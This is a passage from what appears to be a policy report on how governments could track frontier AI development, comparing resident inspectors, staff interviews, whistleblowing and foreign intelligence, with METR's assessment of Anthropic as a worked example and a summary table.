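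**Inspectors on site.** A resident inspector works inside a company permanently, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic give a good indication of what such an inspector might see. Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and the results of unreleased models, and METR learned of three such models that had finished training between July and October. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated how much development was speeding up.

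METR assessed Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to say so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could read the unredacted evidence without publishing it.

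Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk teams, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supports the idea. Someone outside the company could then learn of a new model within days instead of months. The evaluators would still need the company's permission to be there unless a law gave them a right to stay and to report to officials. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it needs for its research.

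Open tools don't make an inspector's work inside a large closed developer much harder, but no government could place an inspector in every group that builds on these tools.

### Foreign developers

A government can't send inspectors to another country's laboratories without that country's consent. States that keep inspectors out of military data centres may well keep them out of classified research too, so other governments would have to rely on their intelligence agencies. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that American agencies collect and analyse more information on foreign AI development, and that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal a secret project's staff, chips and plans, though they would rarely provide a copy of the model to test.

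Sharing helps intelligence agencies because they don't have to steal what Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes, and can concentrate on what foreign developers hold back. In a field where people normally publish, agencies can also learn something when publication stops. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and inferred that the work had become secret. But a foreign group that builds on open weights needs fewer chips and specialists than one that starts from scratch, so there is less for an agency to find.

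Intelligence is also hard to use in public. Outsiders could not judge the White House's accusation against Moonshot without the evidence behind it. Allied governments that receive such evidence privately can do more with it.

### The methods compared

The table sets these methods against the four questions about visibility from the beginning.

| Method | Who | Inputs | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
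| Repeated capability tests | Only developers whose models officials can use | Not shown | Measured, under the test's conditions | Days or weeks after access |
| Metrics of automated research | Only companies that report | AI's share of the work, use of compute | Indirect signs at best | About three months if quarterly |
| Whistleblowing | Possibly a hidden project | Whatever the employee knows | Whatever the employee knows | Unpredictable |
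| Staff interviews | Known researchers and their projects | Plans, methods and obstacles | Informed opinion | Until the next interview |
| Resident inspectors | Only companies that host them | Detailed records | Internal results, including unreleased models | Possibly days |
| Foreign intelligence | Possibly a secret programme | Partial | Rarely measured | Unpredictable |

Inspectors would give the best information on inputs and ability, but only at companies the government already knows about. They would not help with the 12-person firm in the earlier example, which fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to find security flaws. If the firm sells access to its model, officials can test it once they hear of it. But they may not learn about a model the firm keeps to itself until someone who works there tells them.
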